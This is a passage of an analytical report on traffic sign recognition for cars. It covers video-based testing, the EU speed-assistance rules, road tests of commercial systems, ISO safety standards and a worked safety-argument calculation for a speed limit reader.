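The calculation also leaves out false detections, where the system reports a sign that isn't there. Some German coaches have a round "100" sticker on the back showing their own top speed, and a detector may mistake it for a speed limit sign. Every GTSRB picture shows a real sign, so the benchmark can't measure how often this happens.

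### Continuous recognition on a small computer

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) tested the first four steps together on a Jetson Orin Nano, a $399 computer board with more computing power than carmakers usually allot to sign recognition. A detector searches every third frame, a tracker follows the signs in between, and a network assigns each crop to one of 41 classes of Indian road sign. The program stores the last five readings of each sign and locks an answer when at least three agree with high enough confidence. It changes that answer later only if another class appears as often with clearly higher confidence.

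The test set consists of 50,732 hand-labelled frames from four videos of Indian roads. Other researchers had earlier taken a benchmark of still pictures from three of the videos, so Mishra and colleagues could compare still pictures with video from the same camera and roads. They measured detection by mean average precision, which falls when a system misses signs or reports false ones. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together.

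Three earlier recognition systems scored between 90.0 and 94.5% on still images but only 60.5 to 70.5% on video, a drop of 20 to 30 percentage points. The share of signs that they found and classified correctly fell from 84–90% to 63–73%. The new system reached 75.3% on video.

Part of the loss comes from the choice of frames. The still-picture benchmark excludes frames with severe glare or motion blur, while the video test includes every frame. But Mishra and colleagues trained their own networks on pictures from the same recordings, so some of the signs in the test had probably also appeared in the training pictures, and the system might do worse on new roads.

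| Condition | Detection score | Precision of the labels | Signs found and correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense city traffic | 73.12% | 75.23% | 75.33% |
| Rain | 61.20% | 54.14% | 68.64% |
| Rural roads without street lights | 56.60% | 68.12% | 62.10% |
| Unfamiliar signs | 59.44% | 24.04% | 37.05% |

Precision is the share of the system's answers that were right, averaged over the classes. On dark rural roads, the detection score was 16.5 points lower than in the city, but precision was only 7.1 points lower. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the system has more trouble finding signs there than classifying them. A sign lit by headlights is fairly easy to read once it is cropped, but the detector has to find it first.

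The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The rural video contains 1,127 labelled appearances of signs. If each sign stayed in view for two seconds at 30 frames a second, those appearances would come from only about 19 physical signs. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the detection score penalises wrong labels, which makes it harder to separate the two steps.

The classifier was weaker than the detector on unfamiliar signs. This video shows known signs with unusual shapes or lettering, and signs from outside the 41 classes. The detector still found many of them, but the classifier often gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

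The locking mechanism and the memory it uses raised the share of correct results in the city from 64.75 to 75.33%. But when Mishra and colleagues added their tracking, locking and filtering rules to the best of the earlier systems, its result fell from 72.90 to 66.98%. One reason was that a rule meant to remove small advertisements relabelled 13.4% of that system's boxes as "unknown". Developers have to test the complete system, because a component that helps one system can harm another.

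They also tested the system on a 55-minute drive. It processed 16 frames a second, about half its speed on recorded video. The paper gives no accuracy for this drive. At the top speed of 71 km/h, the car travelled about four metres between detections, and a few signs left the camera's view before the system had collected enough readings.

### What European law requires

Intelligent speed assistance shows the driver the current speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or holds the car to it. Schwarzer explains in *Traffic sign recognition and ISA* that the system is mandatory in all cars first registered in the EU since 7 July 2024. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the tests. Manufacturers may use a camera, a map, signals from the roadside or a combination, so the tests check the speed limit that the system determines, and the regulation sets no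 accuracy requirement for the classifier.

- **Signs with a number.** An independent test service picks at least three speed limit signs and places them where the car's map does not list them. The car must display each limit correctly no later than two seconds after passing the sign. At 100 km/h, it travels 56 metres in that time.
- **Signs that imply a limit.** The service also tests at least three signs that change the limit without stating the new one, such as a sign that ends a speed limit. The deadline is the same.
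- **A long drive.** The car covers 400 km of public road, with at least a quarter of the distance on each of three road types (urban, non-urban and motorway) and at least 15% in darkness. The displayed limit must be correct for at least 90% of the total distance and 80% of the distance on each road type.

These requirements apply only when the signs are undamaged and uncovered, the camera has a clear view for at least one second, and there is no blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow. The law therefore leaves out many of the conditions in which researchers found GTSRB classifiers weakest.

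A pass mark of 90% allows the display to be wrong for 40 of the 400 km. A 300-metre stretch outside a school with a 30 km/h limit makes up 0.075% of the drive, so the display could be wrong for the whole stretch with almost no effect on the result.

The class of a sign does not always determine the speed limit. The Official Journal of the European Union (2025) lists a sign for the end of a built-up area that means 90 km/h on paved roads and 80 km/h on gravel. A classifier could identify this sign correctly every time and the car could still show the wrong limit. The law does not require a car to account for the time of day, the weather or a trailer. A car that can't do so may assume the most common case.

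The regulation also requires the system to tell the driver when it can't determine the limit. If it then shows an assumed limit, it must put a question mark beside that limit.

Drivers can switch the system off, although it comes back on at the next start, and they can override automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator harder. The user instructions must state that the driver remains responsible for keeping to the actual limit. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 26.6.2023* (2023), only corrected the text in certain languages.

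### Road tests of cars on sale

Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles and rates them for insurers, published a road test of three cars in June 2026. Its testers drove just over 4,500 miles in more than three weeks, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. They measured accuracy by distance, as the EU does, and also checked whether the display was right each time the limit changed.

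| Car | Correct, by distance | Correct, by change of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The MG met the EU's 90% threshold by distance but was wrong at about one change in four. If all the distance with a wrong display followed a missed or misread change, the average error lasted about a third as long as the average stretch between changes (8.7 / 25.7) for the MG, and about a sixth as long for the BMW. The errors must therefore have fallen mainly on short stretches, or the cars corrected them partway along. Measuring by distance gives such errors little weight, although the limit may matter most on a short stretch where it is low.

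The three cars also made different kinds of error. The Tesla had trouble with electronic signs and with country roads, where its map data was poorer, but its errors were usually only 10 mph in either direction. The BMW made fewer errors, but they were larger. All three sometimes displayed limits that don't exist in the UK, such as 5 or 100 mph. A list of permitted limits would catch these errors without any change to the classifier. Neither Auto Express nor Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* gives the number of limit changes, so the sampling error is unknown.

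Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance told Auto Express that drivers switch the systems off because the systems are not good enough. If so, false readings also reduce safety indirectly, because a driver who has switched the system off loses its correct warnings too.

Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars, had rated speed assistance in both the MG and the BMW 5 Series as "adequate". According to Autocar, Euro NCAP's earlier check used a 60-mile drive and a test track, and the organisation is now introducing drives of about 1,200 miles in at least three countries. Euro NCAP (2025) explains in a protocol for trucks that its speed-limit test is meant to independently check the manufacturer's evidence, not to provide statistically significant evidence of its own.

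A Belgian test found an error that better classification would not fix. The group johanna.be, which campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, spent three days in July 2026 testing Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives the car while a person watches. The group's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches tested in Brussels, averaging 44 km/h when it did. In residential zones with a 20 km/h limit, it drove too fast in 42% of cases.

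The screen often showed that the car had recognised the 30 km/h sign, but still displayed a limit of 50. So the classifier was right and a later step went wrong, though we can't tell which one from the group's summary. The wrong display also weakens the main safeguard, because a driver who believes the limit is 50 has no reason to slow down.

The group has a cause to promote and deliberately chose low-speed streets, so its percentages don't describe driving in general. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), a republished Reuters report, notes that Tesla did not respond to questions. Tesla had published a study that month finding that cars using the system do not speed excessively and keep pace with surrounding traffic. Both findings can be true even if the cars break the limit, as long as the surrounding traffic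 breaks it too.

Speed limits that apply only at certain times caused similar trouble in Australia. In a 100-day trial of the same Tesla system, the University of Queensland (2026) found that drivers had to intervene more than 90% of the time at such limits, which include school zones. Once, the car obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, when it no longer applied.

Nobody had tampered with the signs in these tests, unlike in the attacks on commercial cars, so the errors came from ordinary driving.

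### What the safety standards cover

Three international documents guide carmakers on the safety of such systems, and none sets a minimum test accuracy for sign classifiers.

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise from faults, such as a broken camera cable, corrupted memory or a programming error. It assigns each hazard an integrity level from A to D based on severity, frequency and avoidability. Higher levels require stricter design and testing. At level D, the usual target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours.

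A classifier that misreads a sign while all its hardware and software work as designed has no fault in this sense. Such errors are also far more frequent. At the 240 signs an hour that the Bochum group recorded, a classifier with an error rate of 0.25% would misread a sign about every 100 minutes.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise without a fault. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as a low sun, a faded sign or the sticker on a coach. They classify driving situations by whether they are known and whether they lead to harm. For known harmful situations, they change the design or restrict where the system may operate. To find unknown ones, they drive and simulate until the evidence meets a criterion they set beforehand. They also have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops checking the speed.

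ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both approaches to artificial intelligence. Developers derive an AI component's requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, and specify and check the training and test data much as they would other safety-related parts. For a classifier trained on GTSRB, they would have to record that the data contains no night pictures or 40 km/h signs. They would then have to collect more data, restrict the system's use or show that the gaps do no harm.

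### A safety argument for a speed limit reader

A safety argument connects a claim about the whole vehicle to evidence about its parts. Take a car that automatically adopts the limits it reads. The hazard is that it drives well above the real limit and injures someone. Speed is a major cause of harm in general. IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026), from an American institute funded by insurers, counts 11,288 deaths in speed-related crashes in the US in 2024, or 29% of all road deaths. Few of those are likely to involve a misread sign, so the developer has to estimate this particular risk separately:

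injuries per hour = limit changes per hour × P(limit too high) × P(map does not correct it) × P(driver does not correct it) × P(someone is injured)

Suppose the speed limit changes 10 times an hour, and the last three probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01. The injury rate per hour is then 0.001 times the probability that the car adopts too high a limit. If the developer tolerates one injury per million hours, that probability can be at most 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, a test would need about 3,000 independent speed limit changes without such an error to support that figure. The GTSRB test set has only 421 signs of all kinds. If the map corrects half of the errors instead of nine in ten, the maximum probability falls to 1 in 5,000 and the test needs about 15,000 changes.

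This allowance covers the combined errors of all the steps before the map. If the car misses a 30 km/h sign, it keeps to the previous limit of 50, which does the same harm as reading the 30 as a 50. If the detector misses 5% of signs and half of the missed signs lower the limit, the error rate is already 25 times the allowance of 1 in 1,000, even with a perfect classifier.

The safeguards can also fail together. At roadworks, the signs may be dirty and the map out of date, and a driver who sees the wrong limit on the display is less likely to step in. Each probability in the formula therefore has to apply to cases where the earlier steps have failed, and in those cases it is usually worse than average.

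The developer must also state the intended operating conditions, for example German roads by day and night but not in snow, and provide separate evidence for each claim.

| Claim | Suitable evidence | Contribution of GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| The car finds signs in time | Labelled video of whole drives, by day and night | None |
| It classifies them correctly | New physical signs, with mistakes graded by severity | A first check on daytime pictures |
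| It applies the right limit | Drives past exits, truck limits and timed limits | None |
| It detects unsuitable conditions | Unknown signs, fog and a dirty lens | Familiar signs for counting false alarms |
| The driver can correct it | Trials with ordinary drivers | None |

The safety argument needs updating after the car is sold, because signs, roads and maps change. Under the EU rules, manufacturers must keep speed assistance reliable for at least 14 years and offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. The car must also warn the driver when it detects a failure, including a blocked sensor.

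Manufacturers also had to report how much drivers used the system and how often they overrode the limit it had determined. Overrides are weak evidence about accuracy, because a driver may override a limit because it is wrong or to go faster. To protect privacy, the regulation restricts what cars may record about individual speeding incidents. Records of places where the camera and the map disagreed would be more useful for finding errors, although they would miss cases where both gave the same wrong limit.

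### Two views of the benchmark

Supporters of GTSRB can argue that it was never meant to approve cars. Its official split lets researchers compare methods on the same signs, and they can find bad methods without using a vehicle. When Ferreira and colleagues tested one run-time monitor, it flagged 99% of familiar signs. In the verification competition, small changes to the pixels could fool compact networks designed for cars. A method that fails on small, clean, daytime crops is unlikely to do better on the road.

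Critics can reply that classifying such crops is a solved task and that further gains draw attention away from harder steps. The chain calculation supports them. If the detector finds 95% of signs, improving the classifier from 99.61% to 99.75%, as Yildiz and colleagues did, raises the share of signs read correctly by 0.13 percentage points. Improving the detector from 95% to 96% raises it by 1.0 percentage point, more than seven times as much.

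The critics make a strong case against using record scores to choose a system for a car, but a much weaker one against using the pictures to study how classifiers fail. Rankings on still pictures may not hold for video. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, the system with the best detection score on still pictures fell behind another on video. They recommend video tests in addition to picture benchmarks. A newer dataset would not necessarily solve the problem either, since *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* examined 78 driving datasets and found that uneven coverage and unbalanced data were recurring faults.
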